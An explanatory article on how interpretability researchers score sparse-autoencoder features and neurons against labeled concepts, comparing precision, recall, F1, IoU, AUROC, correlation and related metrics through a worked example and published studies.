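# Scoring how well model features match labeled concepts with clustering and detection metrics

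## What is being scored, and the counts every score starts from

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal activity produces its outputs. Researchers often pick out one part of that activity, called a feature, and attach a meaning to it. They might claim, for example, that a certain number goes up when the text is about dogs. To score this claim, they take inputs on which people or another model have already marked "dog" as present or absent, record where the number goes up, and measure how well that record matches the labels. The measures come from detection, clustering and optimisation, and which features count as good often depends on the measure used.

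### Features, sparse autoencoders and labeled concepts

A feature is any single number that a model computes for an input and a researcher examines on its own. The simplest case is one neuron. A feature can also be a direction in a layer's activity (a weighted sum of many neurons) or one output of a sparse autoencoder. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) use "unit" in the same broad sense in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*.

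Single neurons turned out to be awkward things to label. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One likely cause is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, each as its own combination of neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to pull those combinations apart. It is a separate network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of feature activations z, and its decoder rebuilds x from that list:

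z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. In the basic version, training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, which is the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the total size of the feature activations. The penalty drives most entries of z to zero, so each input is rebuilt from a few active features. The length of z is the dictionary size, and the average number of active features per input is called L0. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons.

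*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that someone can identify across different contexts. It need not have a human name. A *labeled* concept is, more narrowly, a property that annotators or a labeling model have marked as present or absent on each input. A feature may therefore track something real and still score badly because nobody has labeled it.

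SAEs are trained without reference to human concepts, which is the main reason to measure how well their features match them. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* that neither an SAE's design nor how accurately it rebuilds activations guarantees that it aligns with concepts people find meaningful. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) give the extreme example of an SAE with unlimited features and an L0 of 1, which could in theory rebuild every activation perfectly and explain nothing.

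Missed cases also matter in practice. Bricken and colleagues hope to monitor a network for the activation of a specific feature, and Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) point out in *A is for Absorption* that this requires features that fully track a behaviour such as bias or deception. A deception feature that misses a third of the cases is a poor monitor, even if it fires only on deception.

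Comparing a feature's firings with concept labels tests only whether the feature predicts the concept. Barez and colleagues also require the feature to have a causal effect on how the model expresses the concept.

### Where the practice came from

The practice began with image networks. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, showed crowd workers the 60 images that most strongly activated a unit, asked them to name the common theme, and had them mark the images that did not fit. The share that fit was the unit's "precision". Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, introduced the method that most later work builds on, which uses labels fixed in advance instead. They assembled Broden, a set of images with labels for scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, mostly at the pixel level. They counted a unit as on wherever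 its activation was in its top 0.5%, and compared those regions with the labeled regions of every concept. Their score was intersection over union (IoU), the area where both the activation and the concept are present divided by the area where at least one of them is. A unit with an IoU above 0.04 counted as a detector.

That threshold is low. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that even the best example units reach an IoU of only 30%, and that only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit. Bau and colleagues had already addressed part of this objection, noting that other thresholds change the number of detectors but the ranking of the networks stays stable.

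Later researchers made the same comparison with different scores. Oikarinen and colleagues fit 19 existing evaluation methods into one scheme and found that these use F1, accuracy, correlation and several other scores, "often without justification". Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) showed that the choice matters. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, they re-examined units that earlier studies had called object detectors based on precision or IoU, and found that these units missed many images of their object and fired on many images of other things.

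### A small example

Take 1,000 texts. One hundred are about animals: 40 about dogs, 20 about cats and 40 about other animals. Fifty are legal texts, and the other 850 are neither. Annotators have marked every text for four concepts: animal, dog, cat and legal. An SAE supplies four features, which fire on these numbers of texts:

| Feature | Dog (40) | Cat (20) | Other animal (40) | Legal (50) | Neither (850) |
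|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 20 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | the other 25 | 0 |

To compare one feature with one concept, write the firings as a list f, with a 1 for each text on which the feature fires and a 0 for each text on which it does not. Write the labels as a second list y, with a 1 wherever the concept is present. Each text then falls into one of four cells. For feature A and the concept "animal" they are:

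| | Animal present (y = 1) | Animal absent (y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **A fires (f = 1)** | true positives (TP): 60 | false positives (FP): 0 |
| **A is silent (f = 0)** | false negatives (FN): 40 | true negatives (TN): 900 |

In symbols, TP is the sum of f·y over all texts, FP the sum of f·(1 − y), FN the sum of (1 − f)·y, and TN the sum of (1 − f)·(1 − y). Three scores come directly from these counts.

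- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of the feature's firings that carry the concept.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of the texts carrying the concept on which the feature fires.
- F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall), which is the same as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two. It sits closer to the lower of them than an ordinary average would, so a feature cannot make up for terrible precision with perfect recall. The pairs that matter most in the example come out like this:

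| Feature and concept | TP | FP | FN | TN | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, animal | 60 | 0 | 40 | 900 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| A, cat | 20 | 40 | 0 | 940 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| A, dog | 0 | 60 | 40 | 900 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| B, animal | 40 | 0 | 60 | 900 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| B, dog | 40 | 0 | 0 | 960 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C, legal | 25 | 0 | 25 | 950 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

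D has the same row as C. None of the three scores uses the true negatives, and the row for A and "dog" shows why that is sensible. A never fires on a dog text, but plain accuracy would still give it 90%, because A and the dog label are both absent from 900 of the 1,000 texts.

### Absorption, splitting and overlap

Feature A looks like an animal feature that misses some animals. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, where a general feature doesn't fire on cases that a more specific feature covers. They found it in an SAE for the language model Gemma-2-2B. One feature fired on words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but not on the word "short". A feature specific to "short" fired there instead, and it contained enough of the "starts with S" direction to replace the general feature. Once the researchers removed that component from the "short" feature, switching the feature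 off no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling of the word.

The sparsity penalty causes this hole in A. If A also fired on the dog texts, the four features would fire 190 times. With the hole they fire 150 times, which lowers L0 from 0.19 to 0.15, and the reconstruction need not get worse because B's direction can include the "animal" part. (Real SAEs have a much higher L0, typically 20 to 200 according to Karvonen and colleagues.) Chanin and colleagues confirmed the mechanism in a toy setting with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they fired independently, but when one fired only in the presence of another, the SAE learned a detector for the general feature that didn't fire exactly where the specific one did. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one training run.

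The four counts alone cannot establish absorption, because a feature for "animals other than dogs" would produce the same row as A. To tell the two apart, Chanin and colleagues train a linear probe, a simple classifier on the model's activations, to detect the general concept. They then look for inputs where the probe responds, the feature does not, and another active feature points partly in the probe's direction.

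Features C and D are a case of feature splitting, in which several features divide one concept among them. Bricken and colleagues describe this happening as the dictionary grows, with one feature in a small SAE becoming several in a larger one. Chanin and colleagues found separate features for words starting with a lowercase "l" and words starting with a capital "L". They do not consider this necessarily a problem, since both features are easy to identify and a finer distinction can be useful. Splitting still lowers the scores here: C and D never fire wrongly and together cover every legal text, but each gets an F1 of only 0.67 because F1 is calculated for one feature at a time.

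The third complication is that the labels are nested. "Dog" is inside "animal", so every dog text carries both labels. Feature B is a perfect dog detector and a mediocre animal detector. "Cat" is also inside "animal" but has no feature of its own, so its best score from any feature is A's 0.50. Any method that assigns each feature one concept, or each text one label, loses some of this information.

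### Two conventions for precision and recall

Precision and recall depend on which list counts as the prediction and which as the truth, and papers differ on this. Oikarinen and colleagues name two framings and call the choice between them arbitrary. The *classification* framing uses the feature's firing to predict whether the concept is present, with the labels as the truth. The *simulation* framing reverses these roles, for example by predicting that the feature will fire because the text is about animals. Switching framings swaps false positives with false negatives, and therefore precision with recall. True positives and true negatives stay the same, as do F1 and IoU, because both scores treat the two kinds of error alike.

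This can reverse a diagnosis. For A and "animal", the classification framing gives a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.60, because A fires only on animal texts but misses those about dogs. The simulation framing gives a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 1.00. A reader who expects the classification framing would wrongly conclude that A fires on every animal text and on many others too.

The score that Zhou and colleagues computed from the top 60 images is precision in their paper, but it appears under "Recall" in the survey by Oikarinen and colleagues, who use the simulation framing. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) also use that framing in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, where they tested 300 neurons of the language model GPT-2 XL against explanations written by GPT-4. One neuron, with the explanation "days of the week", fired on "Wednesday" but not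 on "Thursday". Huang and colleagues count "Thursday" as a false positive because the explanation wrongly predicted that the neuron would fire. If the neuron is the detector, "Thursday" is a false negative because the neuron missed it.

From here on, the feature is always the detector, so precision and recall are swapped in figures from papers that use the simulation framing. Huang and colleagues report an average precision of 0.64 and recall of 0.50. In the classification framing, these become a recall of 0.64 and a precision of 0.50. On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the test inputs that contained the concept, and 50% of the inputs they fired on contained it. The average F1 is 0.56 in both framings.

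## Deciding when a feature fires and which inputs to test it on

The four features in the example either fire or don't. Real features return a number for every input, so a researcher has to decide how high that number must be for the feature to count as firing. The researcher also has to pick the test inputs, decide what counts as one input, and get labels. Any of these choices can double or halve an F1 score without any change to the feature.

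### Threshold rules

The simplest rule counts a feature as firing whenever its activation is above zero. This suits SAEs, where most activations are exactly zero. Klotz and colleagues apply it to whole images and deliberately ignore the activation's size, so that a feature that responds weakly to one concept and strongly to another scores badly for failing to separate the two. Huang and colleagues used the same rule on ordinary neurons in GPT-2 XL, where it is less natural because nothing in the model's training pushes weak activations to zero. A barely positive value therefore counts as much as a strong one.

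A second rule counts a feature as firing on the top fraction of its activations, such as the top 0.5% that Bau and colleagues used. This works on any scale, but it fixes how often the feature fires without regard to the concept. If the feature fires on a share α of the inputs and the concept is present on a share p, F1 cannot exceed 2·min(α, p)/(α + p). For example, if a neuron ranks all 40 dog texts above the other 960, a threshold at the top 0.5% makes it fire on five texts, and its F1 is 0.22. Its F1 is 1.00 at the top 4% and 0.57 at the top 10%, although the ranking is perfect in every case. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore tune α for each score on a random 5% of the neurons and report results on the rest, but they still think it is hard to find one α that works well for all neurons.

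The third option is to try several thresholds and keep the best. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained SAEs on small language models that had learned chess or Othello from lists of moves. The board after each move is known, so a program can label properties such as "there is a knight on f3" without error. They set the threshold at a fraction of each feature's maximum activation and tried fractions from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. The best fraction was usually 0, 0.1 or 0.2, so in these models counting weak activations seems to raise recall more than it lowers precision.

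In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) ran a similar search on ESM-2, a language model that reads proteins as strings of amino acids. Their labels came from Swiss-Prot, a curated protein database. They scaled each feature to a maximum of 1, tried thresholds of 0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and kept the threshold with the highest F1 for each pair of feature and concept. They used the same thresholds for the model's own neurons, after rescaling each neuron's minimum to 0 and its maximum to 1. A neuron whose values cluster around the middle of its range therefore fires on nearly everything at the two lowest thresholds, so the search probably favours SAE features a little.

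### Where the best threshold for F1 lies

In *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) derived the best threshold for a detector whose output is a calibrated probability, meaning that 30% of the texts with an output of 0.3 carry the concept. F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), and its denominator equals the number of firings plus the number of inputs with the concept. Lowering the threshold just enough to include one more text, which carries the concept with probability s, adds 2s to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. F1 therefore rises only if 2s is larger than the current F1, so the best threshold is half the best F1. A detector whose best F1 is 0.6 should fire on any text with at least a 30% chance of carrying the concept, and no detector should need a threshold above 0.5, since F1 cannot exceed 1.

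Lipton and colleagues also prove a version for arbitrary scores, which is needed here because SAE activations are not probabilities. The detector should fire when the odds that the concept is present, given the activation, are at least the IoU of the best possible rule. In both versions, a weaker detector needs a more lenient threshold.

In the extreme case, a detector gives no information about the concept, so every text has the same probability of containing it, the base rate b. If the detector fires on c of n texts, its expected F1 is roughly 2cb/(nb + c). This increases with c, so the detector scores best by firing on every text, which gives an F1 of 2b/(1 + b). That is 0.18 for "animal" in the example and 0.67 for a concept present in half the inputs, which is at least as high as feature C's F1 for legal texts.

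Lipton and colleagues saw this in practice. They assigned 26,853 subject headings to biomedical articles and set a threshold for each heading to maximise the average F1. Several rare headings that the classifier could not predict, including "Platypus", were assigned to more than a third of the test articles. The problem was not visible in the average because most other headings did well. Averaging the best F1 over many concepts, as the chess and Othello work does, carries the same risk. SAE features are partly protected, since a feature whose activation is exactly zero does not fire at any threshold of zero or more.

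Researchers should also choose the threshold on separate data from the data they report scores on. Lipton and colleagues show that rare labels are especially prone to a winner's curse, in which a threshold looks best only by luck. If a detector is uninformative and a share b of the inputs have the label, then with fewer than about (1 − b)/b² inputs, a threshold that accepts only the highest-scoring input has a fixed chance of beating the true optimum. For "cat", which is on 2% of the texts, that limit is 2,450 texts, and the example has only 1,000. Simon and Zou split 50,000 proteins in half, chose the best feature for each concept on one half and scored it on the other. The board-game researchers used separate data for part of their work. They picked features with a precision of at least 0.95 on 1,000 games and used them to reconstruct the boards of 1,000 others, but their formula still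 takes the threshold that does best on the test boards.

### How common the concept is in the test set

Precision depends on how many inputs carry the concept, even when the feature behaves in exactly the same way. Let r be the recall, f the false positive rate (the share of inputs without the concept on which the feature fires) and p the prevalence (the share of inputs with the concept). Out of N inputs, pN carry the concept and the feature fires on rpN of them. It also fires on f(1 − p)N of the others. Dividing the correct firings by all firings gives

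precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Take a feature with r = 0.8 and f = 0.02. On 10,000 inputs it scores as follows:

| Inputs with the concept | True positives | False positives | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 100 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 10% | 800 | 180 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 1% | 80 | 198 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| 0.1% | 8 | 200 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

The feature looks excellent on a balanced test set. When the concept is on 1% of inputs, most of its firings are false alarms.

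Feature A shows how misleading this can be. As a cat detector, it has an F1 of 0.50 and a false positive rate of 40/980, or about 4%. On a test set made of cat texts and an equal number of randomly chosen other texts, its expected precision would be about 0.96 and its F1 about 0.98, because few of the random texts would be about the other animals that A also fires on.

The best threshold also depends on the concept's prevalence. An activation that implies a 50% chance of the concept in a balanced test set implies only a 1% chance when the concept appears in 1% of inputs. A threshold tuned on balanced data will therefore usually be too low for monitoring a model in ordinary use, where a concept like deception may be rare. An F1 score is hard to interpret unless the test set's prevalence is reported with it.

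### Choosing test inputs by activation

Drawing inputs uniformly at random keeps the natural prevalence, but it wastes labels. If a concept appears in 1% of inputs, a random sample of 50 will contain no examples of it about 60% of the time. Many researchers therefore choose some of the inputs from those on which the feature is highly active.

The best-known case is Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 wrote an explanation for each neuron in GPT-2 XL, then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token. The score was the correlation between predicted and real activations. According to Huang and colleagues, each neuron was tested on ten excerpts, five containing its top activations and five drawn at random, which is called top-and-random sampling. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with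 White-box Language Models* (2024) explains that a small random sample may contain no strong activations, and so may miss what the neuron does. Adding the top excerpts fixes this, but the paper warns that explanations that are too broad then tend to score well.

For example, suppose someone proposes that feature B, which detects dogs, is an animal detector. All five top excerpts are about dogs, so they fit. The evidence against the proposal is the 60 texts about other animals, which B doesn't fire on. Five random texts include none of these about 73% of the time, so in most draws "animal" looks like a perfect description of B, although its F1 is only 0.57.

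Oikarinen and colleagues measured the effect with two tests. One randomly removes half of a concept's labels, and the other adds enough random labels to double their number. A sound score should fall in both tests. With uniformly sampled inputs, correlation passed both, falling for more than 99% of real neurons in each. When they instead sampled 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 at random, the extra labels lowered the correlation for only 60% of neurons, which they class as failing that test.

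Huang and colleagues found an average F1 of 0.56 for neurons whose explanations had all scored at least 0.8 with Bills and colleagues' method. Among these neurons, a higher score did not go with a higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1). Huang and colleagues attribute the mismatch to testing on random excerpts, which rarely include the inputs that would show an explanation to be wrong. Their example is a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001". If 0.1% of excerpts contain "2001", a test on five random excerpts will include one about once in 200 tests, and in the other 199 the explanation can get a perfect score. Huang and colleagues instead had GPT-3.5 list examples of the concept and write sentences around them, so about half their test sentences for this neuron would contain "2001".

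Overly broad explanations account well for the neurons' recall of 0.64, but not for their precision, which was even lower at 0.50. The threshold is a likely cause of the low precision. Huang and colleagues counted every activation above zero, whereas a score of 0.8 was meant to indicate only that the explanation covers most of a neuron's *top* activations. If a neuron responds strongly to one thing and weakly to many others, the two methods will give different results even if both are carried out perfectly.

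In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found another weakness in these test sets. On 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons, GPT-4's predictions had an average correlation of 0.160 with the real activations. A predictor given only each excerpt's average activation reached 0.288. A fair part of the score can therefore come from telling top excerpts from random ones. An explanation can legitimately get credit for this, but it is much easier than identifying which words the neuron responds to. Chen does not show that published rankings of features are wrong.

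Scores also depend on which activating examples are sampled. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) redrew the activating examples for SAE features and scored the explanations again. For one small model, Pythia-160M, the draw accounted for 59% of the variance in the correlation score, and the type of SAE for less than 7%. Average scores stayed fairly stable, but on three of the four scores they tried, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict. Scores used to select individual features should therefore be checked across repeated draws first.

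Importance sampling oversamples the informative inputs and then reweights them so that the result isn't distorted. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, use it to estimate the correlation between a vision neuron's activations and human labels. Labeling the whole dataset for one neuron and one explanation would cost about $600. They use a cheap image model to guess where the concept is present, and sample an image more often when this guess and the neuron's activation are both far from their averages. They then weight each sampled image by its probability under uniform sampling divided by its actual sampling probability, so an image that was ten times as likely to be drawn as under uniform sampling counts a tenth as much. Top-and-random sampling omits this weighting. Importance sampling reached the same accuracy as uniform sampling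 with about 30 times fewer labels.

### What counts as one input

The example counts whole texts, but the same feature can be scored on tokens, passages, pixels or stretches of protein, and the numbers will differ. A token-level score measures whether the feature fires on the right words. A passage-level score usually takes the highest activation in the passage, so one firing is enough for the whole passage to count. Stray firings therefore hurt the score more when passages are long. For example, a feature that fires at random on 1% of tokens fires somewhere in 63% of 100-token passages.

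A feature can have low recall because the labels are coarser than what it detects. "Legal text" describes a whole passage, and if every token in the passage inherits the label, a feature that fires only on "hereinafter" will have very low recall. Simon and Zou found this problem in proteins. One of their features fires on two specific positions in a type of protein region (a domain) that is hundreds of amino acids long. Every firing is correct, but its recall counted by amino acid is 0.011, which gives an F1 of about 0.02.

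They solved this by counting precision by amino acid and recall by domain, so that a domain counts as found if the feature fires anywhere in it. The feature's recall then becomes 1.0, and so does its F1. This is sensible, but the resulting F1 no longer comes from a single table of four counts, so it isn't comparable to an ordinary F1. High recall by domain can also happen by chance. A feature that fired on a random 1% of amino acids would hit about 95% of domains that are 300 amino acids long, and only its low precision would keep its F1 low.

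### Labels that miss true cases

All of this assumes the labels are right. A common shortcut is to have a generative model produce examples of a concept, mark those as positive, and treat every input in an existing dataset as negative. Some of those inputs will contain the concept anyway, and Oikarinen and colleagues point out that such labels are incomplete by construction.

Missing labels make correct firings count as false positives. If annotators had marked only 20 of the 40 dog texts, feature B would have a precision of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.67 instead of 1.00. Researchers who use generated examples mostly avoid this by choosing scores that missing labels barely affect, such as AUROC (the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate) or the difference in average activation between positives and negatives. But these scores also fail to penalise a concept that is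 too narrow.

Oikarinen and colleagues suggest two better options. One is to use the generated examples only for recall, which depends only on whether the feature fires on known positives, and to measure precision on real data that a model has labeled. Huang and colleagues did this. The other is to have a second model label every input, generated or not.

Human labels also have gaps and errors. Simon and Zou examined a protein on which a feature fired strongly without a matching label in Swiss-Prot, and found the missing motif recorded in another database, InterPro. Crowd workers both miss concepts and mark ones that are absent. In the study of vision neurons, they answered wrongly 13% of the time. For a concept present in 1% of 10,000 images, one worker with that error rate would correctly mark 87 images and wrongly mark 1,287. Combining several workers' answers with a prior estimate of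 how likely the concept is, instead of taking a simple average or majority vote, cut the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about five.

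## Scoring one feature against one concept

A pair score is any number that measures how well one feature matches one concept. Precision, recall and F1 are pair scores, but researchers use many others, and the scores for the same pair can differ widely. For feature A and "cat", the common scores run from 0.33 to 0.98, mostly because some of them count as correct the 940 texts that aren't about cats and on which A doesn't fire.

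### Scores that need only the four counts

F1 weighs precision and recall equally. F-beta adds a parameter β that shifts the weight:

F_β = (1 + β²) · precision · recall / (β² · precision + recall) = (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP)

The Fβ score equals F1 at β = 1. At β = 2, a missed text counts four times as much as a false alarm, and at β = 0.5 it counts a quarter as much. The choice of β can change which concept fits a feature best. Feature A has a higher F2 for "cat" (0.71) than for "animal" (0.65) because it misses no cat texts but misses 40 animal texts. Its F0.5 is 0.38 for "cat" and 0.88 for "animal". A β above 1 makes sense for a monitor that must not miss cases.

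In terms of the four counts, IoU is TP / (TP + FP + FN). It carries the same information as F1. Write E for the total number of errors, FP + FN. Then IoU = TP / (TP + E), and adding 1 gives (2TP + E) / (TP + E). Therefore

2 · IoU / (1 + IoU) = [2TP / (TP + E)] · [(TP + E) / (2TP + E)] = 2TP / (2TP + E) = F1

F1 rises whenever IoU rises, so the two scores rank any set of feature-concept pairs in the same order. F1 is never lower than IoU, and according to *Understanding the Impact of Evaluation Metrics in Kinetic Models for Consensus-based Segmentation* (2024), the gap is at most 3 − 2√2, or about 0.17. Bau and colleagues' IoU cut-off of 0.04 corresponds to an F1 of 0.08.

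IoU and F1 rank single pairs in the same order, but their averages can rank groups of pairs differently, as *From Formulas to Protocols* (2026) points out for image segmentation. In the example, B and A have IoUs of 1 and 0 for "dog", which average 0.50. C and D each have an IoU of 0.50 for "legal", so their average is the same. But the average F1 is 0.50 for B and A and 0.67 for C and D. If A fired on just one dog text, B and A would have the higher average IoU (0.505) but the lower average F1 (0.51). Ranking whole SAEs by average IoU can therefore give a different order than ranking them by average F1. Adding up the counts over all pairs before computing either score avoids this.

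Accuracy is (TP + TN) divided by the number of texts. It is nearly useless for a rare concept, because a feature that never fires gets 0.98 for "cat", while A gets only 0.96. Accuracy depends only on the number of errors. A makes 40 errors as a cat detector and 40 as an animal detector, so its accuracy is 0.96 for both. F1 compares the errors with the total size of the two sets. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) writes it as 1 − errors / (firings + concept texts), which gives 1 − 40/80 = 0.50 for "cat" and 1 − 40/160 = 0.75 for "animal".

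Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity. Specificity is TN / (TN + FP), the share of texts without the concept on which the feature does not fire. A feature that never fires scores 0.50. Feature A scores 0.98 for "cat" because its recall is 1 and its specificity is 940/980.

Phi uses all four counts:

phi = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Phi runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when the firing and the concept are unrelated. Most other fields call it the Matthews correlation coefficient. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, prefer it to F1 and accuracy because it is high only when all four counts are good. This matters most for common concepts, because a feature can get a high F1 on them just by firing on every text. If 950 of the 1,000 texts were in English, such a feature would have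 an F1 of 0.97 for "English", but its phi would be 0/0, which counts as 0 by convention.

### Scores that use the activations themselves

The other four scores can take the raw activations, with no firing threshold.

AUROC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold drops from the highest activation to the lowest. It equals the probability that a random text with the concept has a higher activation than a random text without it, with ties counting as half. An uninformative feature gets 0.50 however rare the concept is. If the feature is only ever on or off, AUROC equals balanced accuracy, which is (1 + recall − false positive rate) / 2.

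AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. It is usually computed by summing (R_i − R_{i−1}) · P_i from the highest threshold to the lowest, where R_i and P_i are recall and precision at threshold i. This averages the precision measured at each text with the concept in the ranking. An uninformative feature scores roughly the concept's prevalence, which is 0.02 for "cat" and 0.10 for "animal".

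Pearson correlation compares the sizes of the activations with the labels. For activations a and labels y with averages ā and ȳ it is

r = Σ(a_i − ā)(y_i − ȳ) / √(Σ(a_i − ā)² · Σ(y_i − ȳ)²)

When both lists contain only zeros and ones, r equals phi. Cosine similarity, Σa_i·y_i / √(Σa_i² · Σy_i²), is the same formula as r but without subtracting the averages. For lists of zeros and ones, it equals √(precision · recall).

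Reducing activations to on or off can discard a real distinction. Suppose A's activation were higher on every cat text than on any text about another animal. A threshold between the two groups would make A a perfect cat detector. AUROC and AUPRC would both be 1, while F1 at a threshold of zero would stay at 0.50. Which score is right depends on the purpose. Klotz and colleagues deliberately ignore the size of activations, so they want the lower score.

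A single extreme activation can lower Pearson correlation even when a feature separates the concept perfectly. Suppose B's activation is 1 on 39 of the dog texts, 20 on the last one, and 0 everywhere else. F1, AUROC and AUPRC are all still 1, but the correlation with the dog label is only 0.44 because the one extreme value accounts for most of the variation in the activations.

### What the true negatives do

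With on/off firing at a threshold of zero, the pairs from the example score as follows:

| Feature and concept | F1 | IoU | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy and AUROC | AUPRC | Phi | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, cat | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| A, animal | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| A, dog | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.04 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
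| B, animal | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| B, dog | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C, legal | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

The rows for A show that the metrics differ in more than scale. F1, IoU, AUPRC, phi and cosine all rank "animal" as the best of the four labels for A, but AUROC ranks "cat" first, even though two thirds of A's firings are on texts that aren't about cats.

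To see where the 0.98 comes from, keep A's behaviour fixed and change only the number of irrelevant texts:

| Test set | True negatives for "cat" | F1 | IoU | Phi | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 animal texts only | 40 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| All 1,000 texts | 940 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 9,000 more texts about neither animals nor law | 9,940 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.996 | 0.998 |

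A does not improve from the first row to the last, since it fires on the same 20 cat texts and the same 40 others throughout. Accuracy and AUROC climb towards 1 because both increase with the number of irrelevant texts on which A does not fire. Phi also depends on these true negatives, but it levels off. As their number grows, phi approaches √(precision · recall), the geometric mean of precision and recall, which is 0.58 here. For rare concepts, phi therefore behaves much like F1, which is their harmonic mean.

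This problem is severe for SAE features because most of them are inactive on most inputs and most concepts are rare. Nearly every feature-concept pair therefore has a huge number of true negatives, even when the feature and the concept are unrelated.

### Two tests with damaged labels

The two label tests that exposed the bias of top-and-random sampling come from Oikarinen and colleagues' larger comparison of 18 scores. Each test starts from a neuron and its correct concept. The missing-labels test deletes half the concept's labels, which simulates a description that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a neuron that fires on all cats. The extra-labels test doubles the number of labels by adding random ones, which simulates a description that is too broad. A sound score should fall in both tests.

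They ran both tests in eight settings: output neurons and hidden neurons of image classifiers, detectors for bird attributes such as wing colour, and the output neurons of two sizes of GPT-2. A fall counted if it exceeded 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly, for concepts present in 0.01% to 50% of inputs. A score passed if it fell for more than 90% of neurons in all of these tests, with results for the real neurons averaged over the eight settings.

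Their paper treats the concept as the predictor, so several names have to change here. The percentages are the share of real neurons for which the score fell:

| Score, with the feature as detector | Name in the paper | Half the labels deleted | Labels doubled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | fails |
| Recall | Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | fails |
| F1 | F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | passes |
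| IoU | IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | passes |
| Accuracy | Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | fails |
| Balanced accuracy | Inverse balanced accuracy | 64.2% | 99.5% | fails |
| AUROC | Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 99.99% | fails |
| Pearson correlation | Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | passes |
| Spearman correlation (Pearson on ranks) | Spearman correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% | fails |
| Cosine | Cosine | 99.5% | 99.3% | passes |
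| AUPRC with the concept predicting the firing | AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | passes |
| AUPRC | Inverse AUPRC | 99.2% | 95.6% | borderline |
| Difference in average activation | MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% | fails |

Precision and recall fail because of how they are defined. Extra labels can't lower precision, since every firing that was correct before is still correct. Random deletions can raise or lower recall by chance but leave it the same on average, because they remove labels in equal proportion from texts where the feature fires and texts where it doesn't.

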